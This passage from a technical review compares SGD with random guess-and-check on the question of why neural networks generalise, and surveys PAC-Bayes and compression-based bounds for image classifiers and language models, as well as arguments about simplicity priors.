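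In their main comparison, Chiang and colleagues rescaled the weights of every network, grouped the networks by training loss, and compared SGD with guess and check only within each group. They say in slides about the work that SGD would do much better without this grouping, because most networks from guess and check have higher losses. Reaching a lower loss is part of what SGD does, so holding the loss fixed may remove some of the bias that the experiment was meant to measure.

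Another problem is that the comparison depends on how the starting weights are drawn. Peleg and Hein repeated the experiment with 16 images of zeros and sevens, training 2,000 networks with each method. With weights between −1 and 1, the average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guess and check. When they switched to a standard initialization, which draws smaller weights, SGD's accuracy rose to 96.3% and that of guess and check stayed about the same.

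The large starting weights had in effect stopped SGD early. They made the network's outputs large, so by the time the network classified every training image correctly, the loss was close to zero and the gradient had almost vanished. This left the boundary close to some of the training images. With smaller weights, the gradient stayed large enough to keep increasing the margin. The scale of the weights doesn't affect guess and check, because shrinking all the weights in a layer of this ReLU network shrinks its outputs without changing their signs.

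Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks found by guess and check. These networks already fitted the training data, but further training improved their test accuracy in almost every case. So networks that generalize as well as SGD's must occupy a small part of the region that fits the training data, at least for samples this small.

They then varied the size of the networks, using a LeNet, a fully connected network and a small residual network.

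| Change | Guess and check | SGD | Chance that random weights fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| More width | accuracy about the same | accuracy rises | about the same |
| More depth | accuracy falls | accuracy falls or stays the same | falls |

The last column gives *p* from the previous section, so 1/p is the size of the effective class that guess and check searches. Widening the network enlarged the full hypothesis class but left this effective class about the same size. This supports the idea that the architecture's prior keeps extra width from doing harm. But the benefit of width came from SGD, which found larger margins in wider networks. Extra depth lowered accuracy for both methods, so Peleg and Hein attribute that effect to the architecture. They don't claim that depth is harmful in general, since deeper networks often do better with more data.

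The narrowest network generalised well when trained on 400 images, so it also had good weight settings, but SGD did not find them from the smaller samples.

### Larger training sets

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*. They used methods from molecular simulation to estimate how much of the weight space has each combination of training loss and test accuracy. The logarithm of that volume is an entropy in the physical sense. Across four tasks, the networks that were most common at a low training loss generally did better on new data than the ones SGD found. If this is right, networks trained by gradient descent can generalise worse than a typical network that fits the training data.

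*Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* (2025) reports an even larger advantage for typical solutions on tasks that show grokking (delayed generalisation). It compares gradient descent to cooling a liquid so fast that it becomes a glass. The optimiser lowers the loss so quickly that the network gets stuck in a solution that doesn't generalise. An optimiser based on sampling methods removed the delay.

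Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko suspected that the conflicting results came from the size of the training sets. To test this, they compared random sampling with gradient descent on 30, 300 and 600 images, using all ten classes of MNIST and of Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. Their three networks had between about 76,000 and 152,000 weights. Each weight could be only +1 or −1, so the volume of a region is the number of weight settings in it. The base network has 2⁷⁵⁹⁵⁸ possible settings.

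Guess and check would never finish on 600 images, so they used the *Wang–Landau algorithm*, which estimates how many settings give each combination of training and test accuracy. It takes a random walk through the weight space, usually flipping between three and nine weights at a time. The walk accepts a proposed move with probability

min(1, g(current) / g(proposed))

where g is the current estimate of the number of settings with a given combination of accuracies. Each visit to a combination raises its estimate, which makes the walk less likely to return. Once the walk visits all combinations about equally often, the estimates are proportional to the true numbers, and the algorithm refines them with smaller adjustments. The longest run took 645 hours.

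The table gives the results for the base network. "Random sampling" is the most common test accuracy among settings that fit all the training images. The number of such settings falls so steeply on either side of that accuracy that a random draw would almost certainly score close to it. Gradient descent used the whole training set at every step.

| Dataset | Training images | Random sampling | Gradient descent | Gap in points | Ratio of error rates |
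|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 | 1.7 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 | 2.0 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 | 2.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 | 1.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 | 1.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 | 1.4 |

The gap usually narrows as the data grow, but it doesn't close. The narrowing isn't always steady. For the deeper network on MNIST, for example, the gap fell from 25.7 points to 8.3 and then rose to 12.6. SGD with small batches usually scored somewhat lower than full gradient descent, so the advantage over random sampling does not depend on the noise of small batches.

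The trend is less clear in the last column of the table. On MNIST, random sampling made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. The gap in points shrank partly because both methods were approaching 100% accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST, the relative advantage of gradient descent did shrink. Gradient descent also did better on MNIST with 300 images than random sampling did with 600.

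These figures give a rough measure of the optimiser's share of the improvement over guessing, which is right 10% of the time with ten classes. With 600 MNIST images, random sampling scores 65 points above guessing and gradient descent adds another 13.5, so the architecture and the data account for 83% of the improvement. With 30 images, they account for only 38%.

The remaining share can't be divided between the architecture and the data, because generalization requires both. A random network does no better than chance on average without training data, and more data don't help if the prior has no bias, as the previous section showed for a uniform choice among fitting functions.

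In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) trained networks on 1%, 10% and 100% of MNIST's 60,000 training images. All three networks fit the smallest training set, but training on that set never produced the two better networks trained on more data, presumably because those two occupy much less of the weight space. On the full training set, only the network trained on all the images still fit well. More data therefore help by ruling out large regions of poor solutions, so that a small region of good ones makes up a larger share of what is left.

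Sample size can't fully explain why earlier experiments disagreed, although Pakman and colleagues present it as the reason. Yang and colleagues used between 40 and 2,500 training examples, a range that overlaps with the one Pakman and colleagues used. Network size is another plausible explanation. The MNIST network of Yang and colleagues had just 362 weights for 250 images, fewer than two per image, whereas the base network of Pakman and colleagues had about 127 per image even with their largest training set. Yang and colleagues also found that the advantage of typical solutions was larger in narrower networks, and in one example it disappeared once the network was wide enough.

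Binary weights could also matter, because gradient descent needs a workaround to train them. Pakman and colleagues note that their networks differ in this way from typical ones, which have continuous weights. Their results are good evidence that the optimiser's share of the bias depends on the amount of data, but weaker evidence that this share becomes negligible in large networks trained on tens of thousands of images. No one has tested such networks this way.

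### What theory says about width and depth

Buzaglo and colleagues proved that guess and check generalises if a narrow enough teacher exists, so gradient descent is not always necessary for generalisation. But their theorem gives only an upper bound on the error, so it doesn't show that guess and check does as well as gradient descent.

Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, studied guess and check in *matrix factorisation*, where a product of several matrices is used to recover an unknown matrix from incomplete information. Guess and check generalises worse as the matrices being multiplied get wider, and they proved that it does worse than gradient descent in this setting. However, it improves as the number of matrices grows.

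A two-by-two matrix shows why the effects can differ. Suppose the first row is (1, 2), the second row starts with 3, and the last entry is missing. If the matrix has rank one, its rows are multiples of each other and the missing entry must be 6.

Now suppose the model multiplies a random 2 × *k* matrix by a random *k* × 2 matrix. Each entry of the product is a sum of *k* random terms. As *k* grows, the four entries, suitably scaled, approach independent Gaussian variables. Knowing three of them then gives no information about the fourth, so guess and check can fit the known entries but does no better than chance on the missing one. A product of many small random matrices instead stretches one direction far more than the other, so it is close to rank one, and most such products that match the three known entries have a fourth entry near 6.

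When gradient descent starts from small weights, it can add a bias towards low rank that a wide architecture lacks. If the model multiplies weight matrices together, the gradient of each matrix scales with the others, so the directions that are already largest grow fastest.

Depth helps guess and check here, but it hurt in Peleg and Hein's experiments and had mixed effects in those of Pakman and colleagues. These results are compatible because the effect of depth depends on whether the prior suits the task. If the true matrix did not have low rank, the deep model's preference for rank one would make it generalise worse. For similar reasons, Pakman and colleagues regard the volume hypothesis as a consequence of the bias towards simple functions, not as a separate explanation. Whether a region of weight space generalises well depends on the task, whereas the prior is a property of the architecture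 and how the weights are drawn.

The effect of width also depends on how the model combines its units. *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) considers networks whose output averages over so many units that no single one has much influence. A very wide network can then imitate a narrow one by replacing each unit with many slightly different copies. Conversely, the paper proves that if the Bayesian posterior of an infinitely wide network has low entropy, by a measure that doesn't grow with width, then a much smaller network can reproduce the learned function on every input. Random sampling therefore need not get worse with width the way it does in matrix factorisation.

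### The volume hypothesis in larger networks

Scherlis and Belrose estimate that guess and check would have a 1 in 10^360,000,000 chance of finding Pythia 31M, so it would never find a language model. This doesn't refute the volume hypothesis, which only compares the sizes of regions that fit the data, because the largest of these regions can still be extremely small.

Mingard and colleagues proposed that, to a first approximation, training samples from the Bayesian posterior. Scherlis and Belrose think this strong version of the hypothesis is probably false for real networks. In a valley with steep walls and a gently sloping floor, gradient descent removes the error across the valley much faster than the error along it, so the trained weights are not spread through the valley as they would be under random sampling. Scherlis and Belrose find a weaker version more plausible, in which the chance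 of ending up in a particular low-loss region is proportional to that region's volume.

They tested a related prediction on an image classifier with 3.4 million weights. They trained a "poisoned" copy with an extra term in the loss that rewarded poor performance on a separate set of images. It still fitted the ordinary training images, but it generalised worse. For much of training, the region around the poisoned network was larger than the region around the unpoisoned one. It became the smaller of the two after about 30,000 steps, around when the poisoned network began to overfit.

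This result fits the volume hypothesis, but it compares only the regions around individual networks. Enough small regions with poor solutions could together have more total volume than a few large regions with good ones. Scherlis and Belrose suggest instead measuring the share of starting weights that leads to a given trained network. This share would approximate the probability that SGD finds the network, and comparing it with the volume of the region around the network would test the hypothesis more directly.

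### The optimiser's contribution to a bound

The bound from the previous section covers guess and check, so it needs an adjustment before it applies to SGD. In a PAC-Bayes bound whose prior is the function prior, the main penalty for a procedure that always fits the training data is

ln(1/p) + average of ln( P_SGD(h) / P_random(h) )

The average is over the functions *h* that SGD returns. The two probabilities are of obtaining *h* by SGD and by random sampling, given the same training data. The first term measures how far the data narrow the prior, and the second measures how much further SGD narrows it.

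The second term can be small even when SGD makes a large difference to accuracy. Suppose that only one in a thousand functions drawn by random sampling is as accurate as the one SGD finds, and that SGD picks among those in proportion to their prior probability. This adds ln 1000, or 6.9, to the penalty. If p = 10⁻³⁰, the first term is 69, so on this logarithmic scale the optimiser narrows the choice of functions a tenth as much as the data does. With 1,000 examples, the extra 6.9 raises the bound by about 0.7 percentage points.

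Mingard and colleagues found that, for the most common functions in their experiment, the two probabilities usually differed by at most a factor of ten. When they do, the second term is at most 2.3. However, the experiment covered labellings of only 100 test images. Small differences on each image multiply, so the factor could be far larger for functions defined on all possible images.

The second term is never negative, so with this prior the bound for SGD can never be lower than the bound for guess and check, even where SGD predicts much better. A bound can reflect the optimiser's advantage only if its prior already favours the functions training tends to find, such as a prior chosen after training on a separate part of the data.

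## Do bounds that weight functions unequally give useful numbers?

The bound from the function prior depends on *p*, the chance that random weights fit the training data, and nobody can measure *p* for a large network. A prior based on file compression is easier to work with. If a trained network fits into a short file, in a format someone chose before seeing the data, the file's length gives a bound.

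### The Occam bound

A *prefix-free code* gives each function its own string of bits, and no string is the beginning of another. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin many times and writes down the results as bits. The chance that they begin with a particular string of K bits is 2⁻ᴷ. They can't begin with the strings of two different functions, so these probabilities add up to at most 1. They can therefore serve as the shares π(h) in the weighted union bound from the first section. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function then satisfies

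true error ≤ training error + √( (K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

where K is the length of that function's own description. This is the *Occam bound*, after Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations are preferable.

The bound depends on the number of bits per training example. If a network trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million images compresses to 80,000 bits, or 10 kilobytes, its generalization gap is at most about 0.15. For a network with a million weights stored at 32 bits each, the bound is about 2.9, which is vacuous. The bound is below 0.5 only if the network's description uses less than about 0.72 bits per image.

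The code can be arbitrarily elaborate. It can leave out zero weights, round the others, or regenerate the random starting weights from a seed. But it must not depend on the sample, because otherwise one could define a code after training that represents the trained network with a single bit.

Under any code, a network that exactly fits a random two-class labelling of *n* images almost always takes about *n* bits or more to describe, so the penalty is about 59% or higher.

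### PAC-Bayes as a generalisation

In a PAC-Bayes bound, the learner returns a probability distribution Q over networks and draws a new network from it for each prediction. P is the prior. The version that Dziugaite and Roy (2017) use in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

average true error ≤ average training error + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ)) / 2(n − 1) )

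The averages are over networks drawn from Q. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over the same networks. If Q puts all its probability on one function h, the divergence is ln(1/P(h)). With the prior P(h) = 2⁻ᴷ, the divergence is K ln 2, and the formula becomes the Occam bound with a slightly larger confidence term.

Spreading Q out lowers the penalty, because the learner no longer has to specify every weight exactly. Suppose the prior for one weight is a Gaussian with standard deviation 1, and training moves the weight by 1 from the centre. If the network still works when random noise with standard deviation 0.1 is added to that weight, the weight adds about 2.3 to the divergence, or 3.3 bits. A weight that the network doesn't need can keep its prior distribution and adds nothing.

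The square-root form is a simplification. The underlying theorem limits

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ)) / (n − 1)

where *q* is the average training error and *p* the average true error. Solving this for *p* gives a tighter bound, especially when the training error is small, and the result never exceeds 100%. A bound below 100% therefore isn't automatically informative, and the right comparison is with the error from guessing.

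### Bounds for image classifiers

Dziugaite and Roy obtained the first useful numbers for networks with far more weights than training examples. They divided the MNIST digits into two classes, zero to four and five to nine, and trained fully connected networks on 55,000 images. They then optimised each trained network's weights, and the amount of noise on each weight, to make the bound as small as possible. They centred the prior on the random starting weights, which do not depend on the data. The table shows three of their networks.

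| Network and labels | Weights | Test error after SGD | Test error with noise | KL divergence | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer of 600 units, true labels | 471,000 | 1.8% | 3.4% | 5,144 | 16.1% |
| Two hidden layers of 1,200 units, true labels | 2.4 million | 1.5% | 3.5% | 8,558 | 22.3% |
| One hidden layer of 600 units, random labels | 472,000 | 50.8% | 50.3% | 201,131 | 135% |

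A divergence of 5,144 corresponds to about 7,400 bits, or one bit for every 63 weights. Dziugaite and Roy put the best known upper limit on the same network's VC dimension at 26 million. Their bound grows only slowly with the size of the network, and it correctly gives no guarantee for the network trained on random labels.

The 16% bound is loose, since the noisy network's error on held-out images is about 3%. The bound also applies only to the noisy network. The weights SGD found are well inside the region the noise covers, but the theorem limits only the average error over that region, not the error at any single point in it.

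Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, used standard compression software instead of a second optimisation. For MNIST, they kept only 1.5% of a LeNet-5's weights and rounded them to 16 possible values. The compressed file took up 8.1 kibibytes (1,024 bytes each). Because the network tolerated some noise in its weights, they could subtract 1.9 kibibytes from that size, much as in the Gaussian example. This gave an error bound of 46%, far above the 16% for the two-class task but well below the 90% error from guessing among ten digits.

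For ImageNet, Zhou, Veitch and colleagues compressed a MobileNet, an image classifier designed for phones, to an effective 350 KiB, or about 2.2 bits per training image. The compressed network was wrong on 35% of the training images, and the bound on its true error was 96.5%. Guessing among 1,000 classes is wrong 99.9% of the time, so the bound is barely non-vacuous. The simpler square-root formula would have given about 123%. They point out that better compression would tighten the bound considerably. If a network with a training error of 10% and a test error of 30% fitted into 30 KiB, the bound would be about 32%.

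Training in a random subspace shortens the description further. If the MNIST network that Li and colleagues described with 750 coordinates still worked with 4 bits per coordinate instead of 32, the bound on its gap would fall from 41 points to 14. In *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) built on subspace training and found that networks trained on structured data could be compressed much further than earlier work had shown. They argue that compression alone can explain many of the ways networks generalise.

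### From documents to tokens

Language models raise two new problems for these bounds. The first problem is that their usual loss has no upper limit. This is the *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. The standard remedy is to mix a little of the uniform distribution into the model's predictions, which keeps every token's probability above a fixed minimum and so limits the loss. The second is that the tokens in a document depend on each other, so they are not independent examples.

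In 2024, Sanae Lotfi and colleagues published two solutions to the second problem. The first was a bound that counted each document as one example. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) note in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* that language models have hundreds of times more weights than training documents. The bound was therefore non-vacuous only if the model was compressed by a factor of more than 100, which severely damaged its performance.

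The second bound counts individual tokens as examples. It covers the average loss when the next token at each position in the training text is redrawn from the true distribution, with everything before it kept fixed. This provides far more examples but no direct guarantee for new documents, since the contexts all come from the training text.

Finzi and colleagues tightened the token-level bound by taking into account how much the loss varies. Let C be the length of the description in bits, multiplied by ln 2 and divided by the number of training tokens. With a vocabulary of V tokens, and leaving out a small confidence term, they get

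gap ≤ C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + loss from rounding

Σ measures the variation in the loss, and √(2C) is the penalty for mixing in the uniform distribution. The earlier version's main term was proportional to √C ln V, which is much larger when C is small.

In their example, the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, each weight takes up 3 bits, and there are 20 training tokens per weight. Models trained at roughly this ratio are *compute-optimal*, meaning they reach the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation. The gap is then at most about 1.8 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits). With a training loss of about 2 nats, the total is at most about 3.8 nats. Guessing uniformly would give a loss of ln 50,000, or 10.8 nats, so the bound is non-vacuous. A loss of 2 nats is equivalent to choosing among about 7 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 3.8 nats to choosing among about 45.

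When evaluated on Pythia, a family of open language models, with weights rounded to 4 bits, the bound improved with model size because Σ and the rounding loss both fell. But the largest term, C ln V, stayed the same, since the ratio of weights to tokens was constant and every weight took 4 bits regardless of how much information it stored from training. The bound could improve much further only if larger models needed fewer bits per weight.

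### Requential coding

A network can be described by its training run instead of weight by weight. The decoder already has the starting weights and the training rule, so it needs only the training data to reproduce the network. In *prequential coding*, the model compresses the data as it trains, and the number of bits used for each batch equals the model's log loss on it. The total doesn't depend on the number of weights, but it includes all the unpredictable detail of the text, most of which the model never learns.

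Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, published in July, remove most of that cost by describing a network trained on artificial data. They use two models, a teacher that learns from real text and a student whose description they want to keep short. Each training step has four parts:

1. The student generates a numbered list of possible training batches from its own predictions, using a random seed that the decoder also has.
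2. The teacher picks one of them by a rule that makes the chosen batch a random draw from the teacher's distribution.
3. The description records only the number of that batch.
4. The student trains on the batch.

The decoder has the same student and seed, so it can generate the batch from its number and repeat the step without the teacher.

Each step adds roughly the divergence between teacher and student, in bits, to the length of the description, so the description encodes only what the teacher has learned and the student hasn't. If the two agree completely, the first batch on the list will do and its number takes almost no bits, however unpredictable the text in the batch is. If only a quarter of the student's possible batches, weighted by probability, are acceptable to the teacher, it takes about four tries to find one, and its number takes about 2 bits.

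Qiu and colleagues shorten it further by averaging the teacher's weights over recent steps. They also occasionally restart the teacher from the student's weights and train it briefly until its loss returns to its earlier level, which leaves the teacher closer to the student.

The description of a compute-optimal model takes about 1 bit per weight. At 20 tokens per weight, going from 4 bits to 1 bit per weight lowers the limit on the gap in Finzi and colleagues' formula from about 2.1 nats to about 0.7. Qiu and colleagues report that their bound is tighter than the one 4-bit rounding would give even if rounding did no damage.

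When they trained models of different sizes on the same 2 billion tokens, the bound and the actual test loss both fell as the models grew. Larger models also needed fewer bits in total to reach a given loss. In the compute-optimal series, apart from the smallest models, the number of bits per weight fell as a power of model size. If that trend continues, the guaranteed gap will shrink to zero, whereas VC bounds get worse as models grow. This prediction is based on a rigorous code, while Finzi and colleagues had based a similar one on a rough estimate of the information in a model.

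The bound also tracks overfitting. When Qiu and colleagues trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the training loss kept falling but the description grew faster, so the bound was lowest after about one pass.

This code is impractical for sending a model, because finding the right batch can take a number of tries that grows exponentially with the divergence. A bound needs only the length of the description, and calculating that length takes about 2.3 times as much computation as ordinary training. A more important limitation is that the code describes the student, so the guarantee doesn't cover the teacher, the model trained on real text.

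### Bounds for small updates to a pretrained model

The tightest recent bounds treat a pretrained model as part of the coding scheme and count only the bits needed to describe how later training changed it.

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026), also from July, applies this to a common way of improving a model's reasoning. The model writes answers to problems, a program checks them (for instance, by running tests on generated code), and training rewards correct answers. The base model was Qwen3.5-4B, which has about 4 billion weights.

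Such a model samples its answers, so the same prompt can lead to different rewards. To handle this, they choose tokens in an equivalent way, adding random noise to every token's score and picking the token with the highest total. If the noise is drawn in advance, the answer is a fixed function of the prompt, the noise and the weights, so the Occam argument applies.

To keep the description short, they first train a teacher with LoRA, an ordinary method for small updates that adds a product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix. They then train a student to imitate the teacher on text the student generates. The student's updates are combinations of fixed random matrices, so the description needs to include only the few coefficients. They round each coefficient to one of five values, which takes about 2.3 bits to describe. The bound depends only on the final student, so the search for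 a good solution can use any number of weights.

Zhu and colleagues tested this on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, using about 440,000 to 2.5 million prompts. The guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 percentage points below the student's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the base model's. In the three smaller domains, the penalty for description length was 7 to 8 points, which implies a description of roughly 6,000 to 9,000 bits. The students kept 84% to 97% of the teachers' accuracy.

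*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, November 2026) reduces the description of a model's adaptation to 80 bits. The judges are language models that decide whether another model's response is safe. They start from models already trained for this purpose, such as Llama Guard, and adapt to new data with as few as one number per layer. At 2 bits per number, a 32-layer model needs 64 bits. Standard rounding also stores a 16-bit scale for each layer, which adds 512 bits. The paper's method, LoRA-GT, uses one scale for all layers, which reduces the total from 576 bits to 80.

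Reducing the description length from 576 bits to 80 matters most for small samples. With 792 examples, the size of the smallest dataset used, it lowers the Occam bound on the generalization gap from about 50 percentage points to 19. With 300,000 examples, it lowers the bound from 2.6 points to 1.0.

On BeaverTails, their largest dataset, the bounds on the error rate were between 16.9% and 22.6%, depending on the model, and almost all of that is the judges' training error. Standard LoRA needed between 0.8 and 28 million bits, and its bounds were vacuous on every dataset. But on BeaverTails its judges' error rates were 2.1 to 6.7 points lower than those of the judges with tighter bounds. Lamb and colleagues also bound the Brier loss, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the true label, which tests whether a judge's confidence is justified.

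These guarantees show that a small update to a pretrained model doesn't overfit, but they don't explain why the pretrained model generalises. If the update took zero bits, the model would be a function fixed in advance, and the Occam bound would reduce to the ordinary bound for a test set. An 80-bit update is close to that case. The guarantees also require that the sample wasn't used in pretraining, which is hard to verify when the data are public.

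A held-out test set would often give a better practical certificate. Holding out half of the 792 examples limits the gap to about 6 points, compared with 19 from the 80-bit description. Lamb and colleagues reply that labelled safety data can be too scarce to hold any back, and that a test score reveals little about which properties of a model make it generalise.

### Priors tuned on data

A prior can also use part of the sample, as long as the bound measures training error on the rest. The penalty then depends on how far the final network is from a prior already fitted to data. A prior that depends more on the data can give a better bound, but that bound explains less. In the extreme case, someone trains the whole network on the first half of the sample and tests it unchanged on the second half. The complexity penalty is zero, but the result is a test score, so it explains nothing about training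 on the first half.

Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, compare priors for choosing a prompt that makes a language model classify hate speech. The prior is the probability that a language model would write that prompt. With no text before the prompt, the best one they found had an error bound of 88%. Giving the model a short, hand-chosen description of the task first lowered the bound to 46.8%, with a test error of 11.2%. A description tuned on prompts from an earlier search gave a bound of 69.5%, worse than the hand-chosen one. These numbers are uncertain, because the formula the paper cites gives about 61%, not 46.8%, for the best case with the stated 160 examples, and that would be vacuous for a two-class task.

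### Which network does each bound cover?

| Source | Network covered | Loss | What the prior starts from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and Roy | noisy network, with weights adjusted to improve the bound | share of mistakes | random starting weights |
| Zhou, Veitch and colleagues | pruned, rounded and noisy network | share of mistakes | file format |
| Finzi and colleagues | rounded network with smoothed predictions | log loss on redrawn tokens | file format |
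| Qiu and colleagues | student with smoothed predictions | log loss on redrawn tokens | student's starting weights, training rule and seed |
| Zhu and colleagues | student with a rounded update | share of correct answers | pretrained model |
| Lamb and colleagues | judge with a rounded update | share of mistakes, Brier loss | pretrained judge |

None of these priors depends on the sample, except through minor settings such as the width of a Gaussian, and the bounds include a small term to account for those. But the guarantee usually applies to a substitute for the network of interest. The judges are an exception, because people could deploy them in their rounded form.

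Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, object that a tight bound for an altered network may be uninformative about the original. They divide the input space into regions and bound the unaltered network's error by its training error plus terms that depend on how many examples fall into each region. They report a bound of 0.3 for an image classifier with a validation error of 0.2.

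This bound can't be valid for a network trained on the same sample, because it depends on the network only through its training error. With ImageNet's 1.28 million images spread evenly over 200 regions, the added terms come to about 0.30. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on random ImageNet labels to a training error of 4.8%. The bound would limit that network's true error to about 35% with 98% confidence, but its true error is 99.9%. The proof seems to go wrong where it treats the trained network as fixed before the sample was drawn.

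### Why these bounds can work when uniform convergence fails

Nagarajan and Kolter's examples, in which even the tightest uniform bound on the output set is close to 100%, are consistent with these results. A uniform bound uses one number for the whole class, so the worst function in the class determines that number. An Occam bound also holds for every function at once, but it gives each function its own penalty. Functions that memorise noise stay in the class with very large penalties, without affecting the penalty of a function with a short description.

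Their result does limit how briefly a code can describe trained networks without changing them. Suppose a code fixed in advance could describe, in at most K bits, nearly every classifier that training returns. There are at most 2ᴷ such classifiers, so the finite-class formula would give a uniform bound of about √(K ln 2 / 2n) for them. In Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example, no uniform bound can be much below 100%, so K must be at least about 2.9 bits per training example, whatever the code.

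The surrogate described earlier avoids this limit because setting the noise weights to zero changes the function. The need for such a change may be why the bounds for fully trained networks all apply to altered versions of those networks.

### What a short description shows

A short description shows that one trained network, or a close substitute, is compressible, but not that training can reach only a small set of functions. Dziugaite and Roy described a network trained on true labels in about 7,400 bits. The same architecture also fitted random labels almost perfectly, and its description then took about 290,000 bits.

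Zhou, Veitch and colleagues saw the same dependence on the labels when they compressed a 56-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. They could remove half its weights with almost no loss of training accuracy, even when all the labels were random. When they removed more, accuracy fell faster if more of the labels were random. They also proved that if a learner overfits, the functions it returns must have long descriptions on average.

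At most 2ᴷ functions have descriptions of at most K bits, so the class of these functions can shatter at most K points. Training can end outside this class, depending on the labels, so the class can't serve as the effective hypothesis class or replace the reachable set in a VC bound.

A long file, however, doesn't prove that a function is complex, because most codes describe just one of the many weight settings that compute it. Eamaz and Soltanalian (2026), in *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models*, treat all versions of a network as one if they have the same loss on every input. If three versions have equal prior probability and two of them behave identically, describing their shared behaviour takes ln(3/2) nats instead of ln 3, which saves one bit. On small language models this lowered the bounds by only a few percent, for example from 0.633 to 0.602 bits per token.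 But they could identify only some of the equivalent versions, so the full saving may be larger.

Compression bounds also don't explain why a trained model's complexity is low. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their analysis of training curves, which gives evidence only that the complexity is low. One of them, Andrew Gordon Wilson, has argued more broadly that a preference for simple functions accounts for generalisation in deep learning. That explanation requires an argument about why simple functions suit real tasks.

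## Does a preference for simple functions explain generalisation?

According to many explanations, overparameterised networks generalise because training picks a simple function from the many in a huge hypothesis class that fit the data, and simple functions tend to predict well. Previous sections covered the evidence that networks favour simple functions. That evidence doesn't explain why simple functions should predict well, and computer scientists and philosophers disagree about whether existing theory does.

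### A small class does not assume a simple world

Classical theory also favours simplicity, but it means the simplicity of the hypothesis class, measured by VC dimension. Sterkenburg presents the justification as an argument about means and ends. Anyone who wants a guarantee that training error will be close to true error, whatever the distribution, must use a class with a small VC dimension. This follows from the fundamental theorem and doesn't assume that the truth is simple. If the true relation is too complicated for the class, training error will be high, and we will know to try something else.

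The functions in the class don't have to be simple either. With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, any class of a thousand functions fixed in advance has a gap of at most 2.3 percentage points, whether their decision boundaries are straight lines or highly irregular curves.

The argument extends to large classes through *structural risk minimisation*. This method divides a large class into nested subclasses of increasing VC dimension. It then picks the function with the lowest total of training error and a penalty that grows with the VC dimension of its subclass. Sterkenburg gives an example with 100 subclasses, whose VC dimensions run from 1 to 100. Apart from a constant factor, the penalty for the *k*-th subclass is

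√( (k + ln 100 + ln(1/δ)) / n )

Without the subclasses, every function would have a penalty of √( (100 + ln(1/δ)) / n ). With δ = 0.05, the division lowers the penalty for the 25th subclass by 44% and raises the penalty for the 100th by only 2%. Favouring the small subclasses is therefore worthwhile even for someone who doubts that they contain a good function.

The philosopher John Norton holds that only background facts can justify a preference for simplicity. Here the relevant fact would be that the order of the subclasses matches the domain. Sterkenburg agrees that the method does better when they match, but replies that it makes sense to bet on a match without believing there is one. Afterwards, a low training error in an early subclass suggests that the bet succeeded.

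Structural risk minimisation allows some training errors in order to use a smaller subclass. A network that fits its training data perfectly doesn't make this trade-off, so this justification doesn't apply to it.

### The smoothest function that fits

In *Fit without fear*, Belkin (2021) proposes choosing, from the functions that fit the training data perfectly, the one that is smoothest by some measure. Belkin regards this rule as a very pure form of Occam's razor.

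*Kernel machines* follow the rule exactly. They predict with a weighted sum of similarities between a new input and each training example, and of all the functions that fit the data, they use the one with the smallest norm, a measure of roughness. Belkin describes experiments in which kernel machines fitted noisy labels perfectly and still came close to the lowest possible test error, even with 80% of the labels randomised.

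Fitting wrong labels does little harm if it causes wrong predictions only near them. Belkin's example is a triangle, or its equivalent in more dimensions, with a training point at each corner. The correct label is +1 everywhere, but one corner is wrongly labelled −1. A function that fits these labels and changes linearly between the corners gives wrong predictions only in a half-size copy of the shape next to the mislabelled corner. That copy takes up a quarter of the triangle, but only about a millionth of the shape in 20 dimensions.

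The rule could also explain why larger models do better, since a larger class offers more perfect fits to choose from. But the same reasoning works for any measure, including one that ranks rapidly oscillating functions as best, so Belkin has to assume that smoothness is the "right" bias. Suppose the training inputs are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the value at each is 0. The smoothest fit is 0 everywhere, but if the true function is sin(πx), that fit is wrong almost everywhere between the inputs.

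Smoothness isn't necessary for good prediction. Belkin describes a nearest-neighbour method that weights each neighbour by an inverse power of its distance, so the weight becomes infinite at a training example. The resulting function has a narrow spike at every wrong label, yet with a suitable power its error approaches the lowest possible as the amount of training data grows.

### A soft preference in a flexible class

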